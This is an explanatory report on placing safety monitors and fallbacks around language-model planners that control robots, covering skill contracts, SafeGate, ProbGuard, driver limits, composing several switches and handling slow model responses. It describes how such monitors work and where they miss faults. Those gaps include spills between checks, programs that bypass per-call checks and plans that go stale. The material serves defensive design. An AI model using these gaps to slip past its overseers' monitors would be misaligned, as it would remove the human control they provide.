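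Their system distinguishes three situations. If evidence shows that an action failed, the agent may retry it when the contract allows. If the action worked but something has since undone it, such as a cabinet door that has swung shut, the agent may restore the lost state. If the outcome is unknown, the agent may only look again or stop.

Li and colleagues tested this in a simple simulator, using three small tasks varied across 17 combinations of faults and requests. The agent could complete its task in 14 of these. Their system completed all 14 with adequate evidence and sent no forbidden commands. When the requests went straight to the devices, 11 ended with adequate evidence, and the devices received 14 forbidden commands. In a separate simulated test with six new tasks, an error in translating a contract caused a false stop. The system failed to start one task because its software required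 an action to produce a fact that was already true.

### SafeGate

Writing a contract for every skill and object by hand takes a long time. In April 2026, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, presented SafeGate, which assembles a contract for each command from templates. It has six stages:

1. A language model analyses the command alone, then adds the scene, then adds what the system knows about the user. Each time it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for hazards that the result of the action might create. It also lists missing information.
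2. Software matches each hazard to a template in a library that people wrote, and fills in the objects from the command.
3. A gate with fixed rules rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. If critical information is missing, it asks the user. If the library has no template for a hazard, it asks for a new one. Otherwise it authorises the command.
4. Software combines the conditions from the templates into a contract. Invariants must hold in every state, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions must never become true.
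5. The planner writes a plan under the contract, and a verifier works through it symbolically. If the plan still breaks a condition after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command.
6. As the robot works, a monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then refuses every further action from the planner.

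Obi and colleagues compared the first three stages with other defences on a benchmark of 230 commands. One of these, SELP, checks plans against constraints derived from the command. Two others were language models with only a prompt to authorise, reject or ask.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
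| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | cannot ask |

SafeGate was the only system that accepted more than 90% of safe commands and no unsafe ones. It did less well on ambiguous commands, such as bringing someone a bottle whose contents are unknown. It should have asked about these, according to the benchmark, but did so for little more than a quarter of them. In a simulated household, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard allowed 28. That test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate.

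These numbers measure only the gate, not the contract monitor. Obi and colleagues tried the later stages on a real robot but report only qualitative results, describing the invariants as a useful shield. They give no rates for missed violations or false stops.

The monitor's timing would also be a problem for the open beaker. It checks before and after each action, and carrying the beaker 30 metres at 0.4 metres per second is a single action that takes 75 seconds. If the beaker spilled in the first second, the monitor would not detect the spill until the action ended, more than a minute later. The designer would have to divide the trip into short actions or, better, check the conditions while the skill runs, as in the contract above.

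*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared approval before execution with continued monitoring in 1,000 simulated trials. When conditions drifted after approval, systems that checked only at the start always continued unsafely. With continued monitoring, the rate fell to 22.2%. But the researchers had set in advance the probabilities that the simulated detectors would catch violations, which averaged 60%. The result therefore shows how much detectors of that quality would help, but not whether a real robot could have them.

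### Estimating the chance of a bad outcome

Contract conditions usually have fixed thresholds, so the monitor may respond only when the beaker is already tilting. ProbGuard, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, describe, tries to respond earlier by estimating how likely the current situation is to end badly. It reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a symbolic state. From recorded runs, the software counts how often one state follows another and estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

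(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 prevents a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because nobody has recorded it. If a state has two possible successors and all 28 recorded moves led to the safe one, the estimated chance of the other is 1 in 30.

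Suppose the delivery robot's liquid can be steady or near the rim, and the trip ends in a delivery or a spill. From the steady state, the next state is steady again with probability 0.80, near the rim with 0.05 and delivered with 0.15. From near the rim, the liquid settles with probability 0.50, stays there with 0.30 and spills with 0.20. If s and w are the chances of an eventual spill from the steady state and from near the rim, then

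s = 0.80s + 0.05w and w = 0.50s + 0.30w + 0.20.

This gives s ≈ 0.09 and w ≈ 0.35, so the chance of finishing safely is 91% while the liquid is steady and 65% when it is near the rim. A monitor that intervenes when this chance falls below 70% acts when the liquid nears the rim. It would stop every trip at the start if the threshold were 95%, and would never act in time if it were 30%.

Wang and colleagues measured lead times on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms on a set of safe runs. It warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario, and less than a second before in three of the seven scenarios. Such short warnings would be too late for the beaker, because the monitor's delay and a gentle stop can take up to a second. At 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 70%,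 the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm in all of the safe runs.

ProbGuard was also tested on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. When the estimated chance of staying safe fell below a threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to the prompt so the agent could choose another action.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
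|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved most of its usefulness, but about one run in seven was still unsafe. The agent may ignore the warning, so this version of ProbGuard is not a switch in the sense used here. A designer could warn the planner first and let the monitor stop the skill if the estimated risk keeps rising.

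Calculating the probability took 430 milliseconds per decision, which is too slow for a check that runs 10 times a second. When the software calculated the values in advance and looked them up, the overhead fell to 5–8 milliseconds for small models and stayed below 50 milliseconds for 32 states. In the driving tests, the overhead was about 100 milliseconds.

The estimates depend on the choice of facts and on the recorded runs. If the facts leave out how full the beaker is, a safe trip and a dangerous one can share a symbolic state. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task, although by their own analysis, guaranteeing the accuracy of the estimates takes at least 185 in driving and 530 in household tasks. The operator should collect new runs after replacing the planner, because another model may behave differently in the same state. An AI-based monitor may face extra legal requirements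 in Europe, where the Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

### Approving a program instead of a step

Some planners write code instead of calling skills one at a time. Suppose the delivery robot's planner writes this program to fill a 500-millilitre flask from a pump at a bench:

```
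while weight(flask) < 250:
    dose(flask, 1)
```

The program adds 1 millilitre of water at a time until the scale reads 250 grams. At 10 doses a second, this takes 25 seconds. But if the flask stands beside the scale instead of on it, the reading never changes, so the loop never ends. The flask overflows after 50 seconds, and after ten minutes the pump has carried out 6,000 commands under one approval, each of them an ordinary dose.

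A monitor cannot check this program the way it would check a plan, because the program has no fixed list of steps. The number of doses depends on readings the scale has not yet taken. Branches also multiply the possible paths, so a program with 20 independent yes-or-no tests can take more than a million.

#### Checking the text before it runs

Software can check that some properties hold on every path through a program without running it. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 such checks for control code written by language models. They look for outputs outside the permitted range, divisions that might fail, forbidden operations and paths that return no command, among other faults. For the flask, the designer could also reject any loop without an upper limit. If the planner then adds a limit of 300 doses and no dose may exceed 1 millilitre, the program can add at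 most 300 millilitres, whatever the scale reads. This prevents an overflow if the flask starts empty.

Static checks are less useful when the code is well formed but does the wrong thing. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of web software, reports that these checks mainly find local weaknesses and miss most faults in a program's logic or run-time behaviour. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) gives an example from construction safety, where a script uses a safety factor of 2 to calculate how much a scaffold can carry, although US rules require 4. Such a script can run without an error and still give a dangerous answer. In the flask program, a planner that mixed up two acid concentrations could write a harmful number that was well within the permitted range.

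#### Intercepting each call

A monitor can also be placed between the program and the devices. *STELP* (2026) describes software that runs a generated program statement by statement and sends the program's calls to outside tools through a separate service. The safety controls are independent of the program, so the language model cannot remove them by writing different code. On the delivery robot, such a monitor would receive the actual values of each call and keep a running total for the flask. It could block any dose that would take the total past 300 millilitres, even if the program had no limit.

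*STELP* also retries failed calls automatically, which is useful for databases but dangerous for pumps. If a pump delivered a dose but its reply was lost, a retry would deliver a second dose, the problem Li and colleagues analyse. The robot version should therefore retry only actions that are harmless to repeat.

The program can also do harm by making no calls. If it switches on a hot plate and then gets stuck in a calculation, the monitor has nothing to intercept while the plate stays hot. The contract for the hot plate therefore needs a time limit enforced outside the program.

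#### Limits inside the driver

The driver is the software that passes commands to a device. A limit set in the driver applies to every program that uses the device, including one that bypasses the monitor. Suppose two programs fill the same 500-millilitre flask and each has its own limit of 300 millilitres. Together they could pour in 600 millilitres without either exceeding its limit. A counter in the pump's driver would stop them if it had a record of which flask was under the pump.

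Most drivers have little such information, so other components have to supply it. When carry_open starts, for example, the monitor at the skill could lower the wheel driver's speed limit from 1 metre per second to 0.4. If the program crashed during the carry, the lower limit would have to stay in place until the monitor confirmed that the beaker was safe.

| Where the check sits | What it can prevent in the flask example | What it still misses |
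|---|---|---|
| Program text | a loop without a limit or a dose outside the range | a flask that is already half full |
| Each call | a dose that takes this program's total too high | harm while the program makes no calls |
| Device driver | an excessive dose from any program | the wrong liquid in the pump |

### The Model Hardware Standard

The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic released as a research preview in August 2026, puts safety limits in device drivers. It lets AI agents operate laboratory equipment such as microscopes, liquid handlers and robot arms. Each device gets a driver with simple commands to read or set a value. The driver produces a reference file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. A manufacturer could, for example, limit the speed and angles of a heavy arm, according to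 NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots*.

The agent can combine these commands into scripts when a task is long or needs faster responses than the agent can give. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked the effect with a camera, then wrote a script that aligned the laser without further reasoning by the model. At the quantum-computing company QuEra, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that recovery took six seconds, compared with 150 for the engineers' earlier script.

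These scripts are useful because the model no longer takes part in each step, but this also means it cannot notice a problem while they run, so the driver's limits have to contain any error in the script. In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Digital Trends, the standard blocked six deliberately caused faults before any hardware moved. This shows that the limits can work, but six faults are too few to estimate how often the limits fail.

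Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had a fault that such limits do not address. They were using the standard to automate a test of how much protein a sample contains, and some samples foamed. Claude treated the resulting errors as a software problem and, according to Digital Trends, kept repeating the same command. The researchers had to explain that the fault was physical and needed a physical fix.

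A limit on speed or volume would not have stopped those retries, because the commands stay within the limit even when the sample contains foam. If a liquid handler draws up 100 microlitres and a fifth of that is air, the command was correct and the device may report success, but the next tube receives only 80 microlitres of liquid and the protein measurement may be wrong. A contract could require the robot to weigh the tube afterwards and call a person after two failures. Weighing would show that liquid was missing, but someone would still have to work out why.

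Outsiders cannot yet assess the standard's limits in detail. Digital Trends notes that Anthropic has not published a schema, so it is unclear whether a limit can depend on conditions such as whether a container is open. Users can describe a device in ordinary language, and if they leave something out, the agent could lack a fact it needs. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* adds that the announcement gives no details of authentication, permissions, audit logs or protection against altered drivers. A limit in a driver offers little protection if an attacker can replace the driver. Anthropic plans to develop further safety evaluations with its partners before it makes the standard open source.

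### Harms that satisfy every contract

Two skills can each obey their contracts and still cause harm together. Suppose the delivery robot carries an open beaker of solvent to room 3 and puts it on a bench. Half an hour later, the robot follows another order and switches on a hot plate next to the beaker. It met the first contract by keeping the beaker level and moving gently, and it met the second because the hot plate was empty, but the solvent may catch fire.

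The contracts can prevent this if the first records "open solvent on bench 3" in the state it leaves behind and the second forbids open solvents nearby. Whoever writes the contracts then has to use the same terms in both and think of the combination. With 30 skills, there are 870 ordered pairs and 24,360 ordered sets of three. A monitor that follows facts across tasks can help with combinations someone has identified. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a second request sends an agent out of the kitchen with the stove still on, and the monitor tracks the stove, the agent's location and the time together.

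A monitor that checks 10 times a second can also miss fast events. If the beaker slips out of the gripper, it falls about 20 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds before the fallback starts. A 30-millisecond jolt may be enough to spill the liquid, but the monitor misses it 70% of the time because it occurs between two readings. Filtering at the control rate can limit jolts from the robot's own motors, but it cannot catch a falling beaker, for which a tray under the gripper would help more.

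Finally, a contract may leave out an effect altogether. The contract for the open beaker covers spills but not vapour, so it would allow the robot to carry solvent past a flame at a steady 0.4 metres per second. *Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* gives a simpler case, a robot with no skill for recharging its battery. Such a robot cannot keep driving forever, but the model of its skills was not detailed enough to prove this. SafeGate asks a person for a new template when its library does not cover a hazard, but only if its language model has already identified the hazard.

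## Making several switches work together

A contract at the skill boundary can limit how fast the delivery robot carries a beaker. The robot still needs a switch at the plan to keep it out of closed rooms and one at the wheels to brake for people. The designer then has to check that the three switches together cover the whole safety requirement and that none of them counteracts another.

### Dividing one requirement

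Desai and colleagues divided a requirement in this way for a drone that patrols a simulated city. The drone must never hit an obstacle or crash because its battery is empty. They split the rule about obstacles in two, which gave three requirements, each with its own switch:

- **Safe route.** The path between the planned waypoints must not touch an obstacle. The untrusted component is a planner built on a public software library, into which the team deliberately put bugs.
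- **Safe tracking.** The drone must stay close to the planned path and avoid collisions. The untrusted controller comes from an open-source autopilot and overshoots corners at high speed. The fallback is a slower controller, which the team generated with a tool for provably safe tracking.
- **Enough battery.** The drone must land before its charge runs out.

The first two requirements together prevent collisions. For example, if every planned path stays at least 1 metre from the obstacles and the drone never strays more than 0.8 metres from its path, the drone stays at least 0.2 metres from every obstacle.

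The battery switch makes the drone land when b − c < L, where b is the current charge, c is the most charge the drone could use in two check periods, and L is the charge it needs to land from its maximum height. If L is 10% and c is 0.5%, the drone starts landing once its charge falls below 10.5%. It resumes its original plan only when the charge is above 85%, so control cannot switch rapidly back and forth between landing and the plan.

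#### The composition theorem

Desai and colleagues call an untrusted component, its fallback and its monitor a module. They prove that a set of modules satisfies all of its safety requirements at once under three conditions:

- every module meets the conditions of the single-switch proof;
- no two modules share a component;
- no two modules write to the same output, although they may read the same inputs.

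The proof is short because each module's proof already holds whatever the rest of the system does. Adding a second module only restricts what the rest of the system can do, so the first module's proof still holds.

Allowing for any behaviour is a strict requirement, even on the drone. The battery module cannot land the drone by itself. It sends a landing plan, which the tracking module has to fly, so L must be large enough for a landing under whichever tracking controller is in charge. The tracking fallback is slower than the untrusted controller, so a landing under it may use more charge. When one module switches, another may also have to switch, and Desai and colleagues leave this coordination to future work.

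In their simulations, the drone flew about 1,505 kilometres between random points, and the untrusted components had control more than 96% of the time. The 34 simulated crashes described earlier, about one for every three hours of flight, happened because fallbacks started late. Each added switch is another program that needs processor time, so adding switches without a real-time operating system may make such delays more likely. The team also ran the software on a real drone.

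#### Which conditions a language-model planner can meet

| Condition | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Separate components | possible, if the monitor and fallback do not depend on the planner's model |
| Separate outputs | possible, if the planner only issues steps and its code cannot reach the motor drivers |
| A known longest time between decisions | possible only with an outside clock that treats a late answer as no answer |
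| A fallback that is safe from every safe state | rarely, because a step such as goto(dock) relies on an unverified skill |
| Safety whatever the other modules do | no, because a step's safety depends on how the skill carries it out |

The last row rules out the simple form of the theorem. The designer can instead use a chain of assumptions in which each layer relies only on the layer below. Suppose the robot must keep out of the cell-culture room. The switch at the plan approves only routes that keep the robot's edge at least 0.8 metres from the doorway, on the assumption that the robot never strays more than 0.7 metres from the route. Of those 0.7 metres, the switch at the skill allows 0.5 for ordinary driving and leaves 0.2 for corrections by the filter at the wheels. The filter must keep its corrections within 0.2 metres whatever the upper layers send.

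The switches' assumptions about each other must not be circular. If the filter at the wheels relies on the planner to avoid crowded corridors, and the planner relies on the filter to avoid people, one mistake could invalidate the safety arguments for both.

### Access decides the design

Designers can put switches only at the layers the manufacturer lets them access. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues explain this limit in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (October 2026). They flew a small satellite with a neural network that had to aim a sensor in a given direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The network issued waypoints (target orientations), and a conventional control system turned the satellite toward them.

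A designer who has access only to the waypoints can switch to a backup controller or use a *command reference governor*, which adjusts the target a controller receives instead of the commands it sends. Hobbs and colleagues warn that both tend to intervene unnecessarily, and that neither can directly enforce limits on quantities such as torque and velocity. A safety filter can enforce several such limits at once with small corrections, but it needs access to the lower-level commands. Hobbs and colleagues leave the results for their own safety switches to a later paper, so this comparison is based on engineering reasoning, not measurements.

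The open beaker example shows why the argument is sound. Suppose the delivery robot accepts only destinations as commands, and the designer wants to hold it to 0.4 metres per second. A governor could send a new destination 0.4 metres ahead every second. The average speed would be right, but the robot might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the first half of each stretch and brake equally hard for the second. It would speed up to 0.9 metres per second and stop again every second, which is worse for the beaker than a steady drive at full speed.

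Hobbs and colleagues had a related problem when they ran their network on the satellite's processor, connected to a simulator. They had to make the network send waypoints less often so that the satellite could settle between manoeuvres. A buyer of the delivery robot would do better to ask the manufacturer for an adjustable limit on speed and acceleration. If the robot has no such limit, it should carry only closed containers.

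### Choosing a fallback for each layer

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery guardrails, which only avert a particular danger, from reversionary guardrails, which hand control to a simpler controller that can also finish the mission. A brake at the wheels is a recovery guardrail because it prevents a collision but doesn't complete the delivery. A hand-written routine for the robot's most common delivery would be a reversionary guardrail. Plan-level hazards often need a fallback that can carry out part of the mission. For example, in Tsai and Hariri's driving tests, a fallback that slowed the car could not send it back for a missed checkpoint.

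A switch at the planning stage can reject a step and have the planner replan. If this happens halfway through a delivery, the robot also needs something safe to do until the new plan arrives, and the designer has to choose that behaviour in advance.

A switch at the skill level can finish the current action, undo it or hold the robot still. Finishing makes sense when the action is nearly done and the danger is elsewhere. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a way for robot arms to undo an action. The system stores safe waypoints during the task, predicts hazards to the robot and nearby objects, and can send the arm back to one of the waypoints. Moving back is enough to undo a reach into a cupboard, but not to undo pouring a liquid.

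*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) puts such responses in order for moments when no proposed action is safe. The robot first tries a safe stop. If that fails, it reverses to the last state in which it had a safe action, then asks the planner for more options, and finally requests a human operator. This order assumes that engineers have already checked that stopping is acceptable in every state where the robot may operate.

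The delivery robot does not satisfy that assumption, so its designer should work out a fallback for each stage of each skill.

| What the robot is doing | If it froze | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along an empty corridor | no harm | brake and wait |
| Carrying an open beaker | a sudden stop may spill it | brake gently, unless a person is too close |
| Pouring from a bottle | the liquid keeps running | turn the bottle upright, then hold |
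| Passing through a fire door | the door cannot close | drive on or back out, whichever way is clear |
| Holding a bottle that has begun to leak | the leak spreads where people work | take it to a spill tray |

Freezing the arm mid-pour can spill much more than turning the bottle upright. If the bottle pours 10 millilitres a second and the arm needs 0.6 seconds to turn it upright, at most 6 millilitres more run out. If the arm instead freezes for 10 seconds while the planner thinks, 100 millilitres run out.

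#### Taking over in the middle of a task

Refusing to start a task is different from stopping it halfway. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies trained to suppress a forbidden task. In simulation, an ordinary policy began the task, then the trained one took over. Some trained policies never turned on a stove from the starting position, but did so in nearly every run when they took over early and in every run when they took over midway. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

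To fix this, they train the policy to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. On the main set of tasks, the robot completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of runs after a takeover, compared with 99.7% for the original policy. It had no drops or falls, and on two of the three groups of tasks the held object ended up an average of 3.1 centimetres from where it had been.

These results cover only tasks where holding works. Before training, the team tried a scripted hold from the states where a takeover might happen, and kept only tasks in which it prevented both the forbidden outcome and physical incidents. They note that an unstable object, or contact already under way, may call for controlled motion instead. For a switch designer, the scripted hold is the more useful part of the work, because an engineer can inspect it and test it at every stage of a skill, whereas a hold that the policy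 has learned is still part of the untrusted component.

#### Ships and human operators

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation models on the bridge* that stopping a vessel to wait for a human is sometimes impossible and can increase the danger. When an alert comes, their system draws up to 15 short, straight paths over open water on the camera image. A vision-language model picks one of these paths or station-keeping, in which the thrusters hold the vessel in place. The model can respond to a diver's flag or a fire, but only by choosing one of these options.

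If the model answers late or in the wrong format, or if the software finds no usable path, the vessel keeps station and notifies the operator. A joystick can override the system at any time, and the system never edits the voyage plan. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels in which people needed more than 20 seconds to take over. At the system's cautious speed of 1 knot, the vessel covers about 10 metres in that time. A designer whose fallback is to call a human therefore needs a second fallback that keeps the machine safe until the human is ready.

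### Waiting for a slow model

The timing is hardest when a language model has to choose the fallback. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, proposed an influential solution called AESOP, which splits the judgement between a fast detector and a slow model:

1. Before deployment, software turns descriptions of ordinary scenes into vectors of numbers and stores them.
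2. During flight, the detector turns the current scene into a vector and measures how closely it resembles the stored ones. A poor match counts as an anomaly.
3. An anomaly triggers the language model, which decides whether to continue or which fallback to use.
4. Meanwhile the motion controller keeps every fallback on offer to the model reachable.

The fourth step makes the delay safe. In each control cycle, the controller plans the normal route and one route to each recovery region, such as an empty field where a drone could land. It forces all the recovery routes to share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the model may take. Once the detector fires, the controller keeps those options open while it waits for the model's answer, then commits to one. In practice the drone slows down, because it would otherwise fly past some of its options.

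Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone then always respects its limits and always has at least one fallback available. If the model picks a fallback, the drone reaches that region within the planning horizon plus one step, counted from the anomaly. The proof assumes that the drone starts with a workable set of routes, that it can stay safely in each region, and that the model answers within K.

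#### The timing in numbers

In simulation, the controller planned 4 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds and allowed the model 1.5 seconds to respond, which left 2.5 seconds to reach a landing area. At the drone's average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the shared part of the routes is up to 3.75 metres long.

Recognising the objects and computing the vector together took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's onboard computer. The language models ran remotely and took much longer when they reasoned step by step.

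| Model | Average delay | Distance at 2.5 m/s | Average plus three standard deviations | Distance at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1 s | 8 m | 5.7 s | 14 m |
| GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 47 m | 30.6 s | 77 m |

K has to be a maximum, so the fourth column is a better guide than the second. Both values in the fourth column exceed the 4-second planning horizon, so with either model the controller would have to plan further ahead and find recovery routes that stay open longer.

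The same calculation applies to the delivery robot at lower speed. Suppose one of its fallbacks is an alcove 1.5 metres ahead and the model may take 3 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the robot would pass the alcove halfway through the wait. To keep the alcove available, it has to slow to an average of 0.5 metres per second, or 0.15 if the model may take 10 seconds.

#### What the tests showed

Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two other planners in 500 simulated scenarios.

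| Planner | Drone reached the region the model chose |
|---|---|
| Looks for a fallback route only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps fallback routes ready but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The comparison shows that keeping fallback routes ready helps little unless they stay open until the model's answer arrives. It does not show that the model chose well. In a separate test on written flight scenarios, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

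The detector also raises false alarms by design. In most tests, the team set its threshold to classify 95% of ordinary scenes as normal, so about one in 20 triggers the slow model. Sinha and colleagues left open which fallback the drone should take if the model does not respond in time.

#### Later systems

*Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) attaches conditions to a language model's decision in a simulated car to detect when the decision is out of date. A fast supervisor checks these conditions at every step, which lets the car reuse one decision for about 4 seconds. When the conditions no longer hold, the supervisor issues a verified fallback action within one step and requests a new decision from the language model.

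*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) removes the need for a maximum delay. The robot follows its current plan while the model thinks, and a clock makes it brake at a deadline whether or not an answer has arrived. The deadline is the last moment the robot could start braking and still avoid the walls and everywhere a pedestrian is likely to be. The areas where pedestrians are likely to be grow with time because predictions get worse.

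Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second toward a person 6 metres away, and the region around the person grows by 0.5 metres per second. If the robot starts to brake after s seconds, it has travelled s + 0.25 metres when it stops, and the region has a radius of 0.5(s + 0.5) metres. The distance and the radius must add up to no more than 6 metres, so s is at most 3.67 seconds. Iqbal tests deadlines in steps of 0.2 seconds, so the latest one that meets this limit is 3.6 seconds. If the model needs longer than that, the robot brakes at 3.6 seconds.

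The method let a small model, Qwen3-4B, reason at length in simulated missions. Full reasoning cut wrong decisions from 25% to 1% when the robot interpreted corridor signs, and from 37% to 2% for delivery requests. On a desktop computer, with a medium limit on reasoning, the robot had 64% fewer late arrivals on sign missions when it drove until the deadline than when it stopped at once to think.

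The robot never collided while moving. In 23% of the main simulated missions, however, and in 32% of those with the model running live on an onboard computer, a pedestrian walked into the robot after it had stopped. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, so real rates should be lower. But the safety check doesn't cover the time after the robot stops, and a robot standing in the middle of a corridor can be an obstacle. A designer could combine the two approaches by having the robot keep an alcove reachable until the deadline and then drive into it without waiting for the model. This would also answer the question AESOP left open.

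Models and monitors that share a computer slow one another down. On Iqbal's onboard computer, a camera-processing load cut the language model's speed from 10 to 5.9 tokens per second. Full reasoning met the targets for safety, correct decisions and punctuality when the computer was otherwise idle, but missed the punctuality target under this load. The designer should therefore measure the planner's delay with every switch running.

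### Giving control back

As noted earlier, a robot can be physically fit to resume while its plan is out of date. Before the delivery robot's planner resumes, four things should be true:

- The robot is in a state where the planner may safely have control, and any skill that the switch interrupted has reached a stable end.
- The cause of the takeover has gone, and has stayed away long enough that the switch won't fire again at once.
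- The planner has received a fresh description of the robot, what it is holding and what happened.
- The planner has produced a new plan, and every switch that would check an ordinary plan has approved it.

The last condition needs care while the robot is moving, because its position will have changed by the time the check finishes. Iqbal's controller schedules the change of plan for a fixed time after the model answers. It estimates a range for the robot's position, heading and speed at that moment, then checks the new route from every extreme of that range. If the check finishes too late, the old deadline stays in force. In the live tests, this step rejected two to seven times as many new plans as in offline replays, and the robot stopped more often as a result.

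The designer also has to decide how soon the planner should regain control after a switch fires. A short wait gives the planner more time in control but risks repeated takeovers. If the switch at the wheels fires when a person is 1.1 metres away, and the robot resumes at 1.2 metres, one small step towards it will stop it again. Resuming only at 2 metres, or after 3 seconds without the switch firing, prevents this with little added delay.

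### When switches conflict

#### A correction that leaves the approved route

Suppose a trolley rolls toward the delivery robot, and the filter at the wheels steers the robot aside through the open door of the cell-culture room. This prevents a collision but breaks the contamination rule. The plan did not change, so the monitor at the plan still records the robot as in the corridor.

The designer can prevent most such cases by giving the filter the edges of the approved route as a second constraint. The filter then steers within those edges, or brakes if it cannot. If no command satisfies both constraints, protecting people comes first, and the robot may leave the route. It must then report where it went. The monitor at the plan should cancel its approval, mark the cell-culture room as possibly contaminated, and check a new plan that starts from the robot's actual position.

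#### Rejections that leave the robot stuck

Two switches can also leave the robot stuck even when both work correctly. Suppose the planner proposes the north corridor, and the switch at the plan rejects it because that corridor is closed. The planner then proposes the south corridor, where the switch at the wheels stops the robot in front of a parked trolley. If the planner learns only that its latest proposal failed, it may return to the north corridor and alternate between the two indefinitely. At one proposal every 5 seconds, that is 120 failed proposals in ten minutes.

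Each rejection should therefore come with a reason and an expiry time, and the planner should receive every rejection still in force. The north corridor may be closed until 6 o'clock, while the trolley may move within minutes. The robot also needs a limit, such as three rejections or 30 seconds without progress, after which it goes to a safe waiting place and calls a person. A robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside its collision rate.

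#### Fallbacks that disagree

*SOTER on ROS* (2020), a later version of Desai and colleagues' framework, includes a case study of two wheeled delivery robots. Each robot has three monitors, each with a different fallback. If the robots are about to collide, one waits for the other. If a robot is about to leave its permitted area, it skips to the next destination. If its battery is low, it drives to its charger. Several monitors can fire at once, so the programmers had to combine the decisions by hand. They used a fixed order, with collision first, then the permitted area, then the battery.

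The three fallbacks steer the same wheels, so the composition theorem, which requires separate outputs, does not resolve this conflict. A fixed order determines which fallback acts, but it can break the guarantee of the one that has to wait. Suppose the delivery robot needs 12% of its charge to reach the dock, and the collision switch may hold it in place for up to 10 minutes, which uses another 2%. The battery switch then has to fire at 14%. If the maximum wait is unknown, no threshold is enough, and the robot needs a different solution, such as calling someone to move it.

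For the delivery robot, four rules would settle most conflicts:

1. The switch that protects people from a moving robot takes priority over the others, because it has the least time to act.
2. Among the commands it permits, the robot uses one that also satisfies the other switches, if there is one.
3. An upper layer may tighten a limit in a lower layer but never loosen it.
4. Every switch that may have to wait for another includes the longest possible wait in its own margin.

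The second rule is easier to follow with a filter than with separate fallbacks. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter can satisfy several constraints at once, while a switching design usually handles only one or a few.

#### What the lower layers have to report

Commands normally pass down the stack, so designers can easily forget that reports also have to travel up. Without those reports, the upper layers keep working from a description of the world that stopped being true when a safety switch took over.

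| What happened | What the lower layer reports | What the upper layer does |
|---|---|---|
| The filter changed the robot's path | where the robot went and where it is now | cancels the old approval and checks a new route |
| A skill stopped early | the stage it reached and what the gripper holds | treats the step as unfinished |
| The outcome of an action is unknown | that it is unknown | looks again before repeating anything |
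| A switch rejected a step | the rule, the reason and when to try again | leaves that option out until then |
| A fallback is still running | how long it may last | checks deadlines and battery again |

The switches should generate the reports and send them directly to the monitor that checks plans. If the reports went through the planner, it could misinterpret or omit one, and the monitor would then check the next plan against an inaccurate record.

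## Testing a placement and getting it approved

The priorities, margins and reports that connect the delivery robot's switches may fail on the real machine even if the design looks right. A designer can test them by putting known faults into the robot and recording which switch stops each one. The manufacturer will also need those records to show that the robot complies with the law.

### Injecting faults one layer at a time

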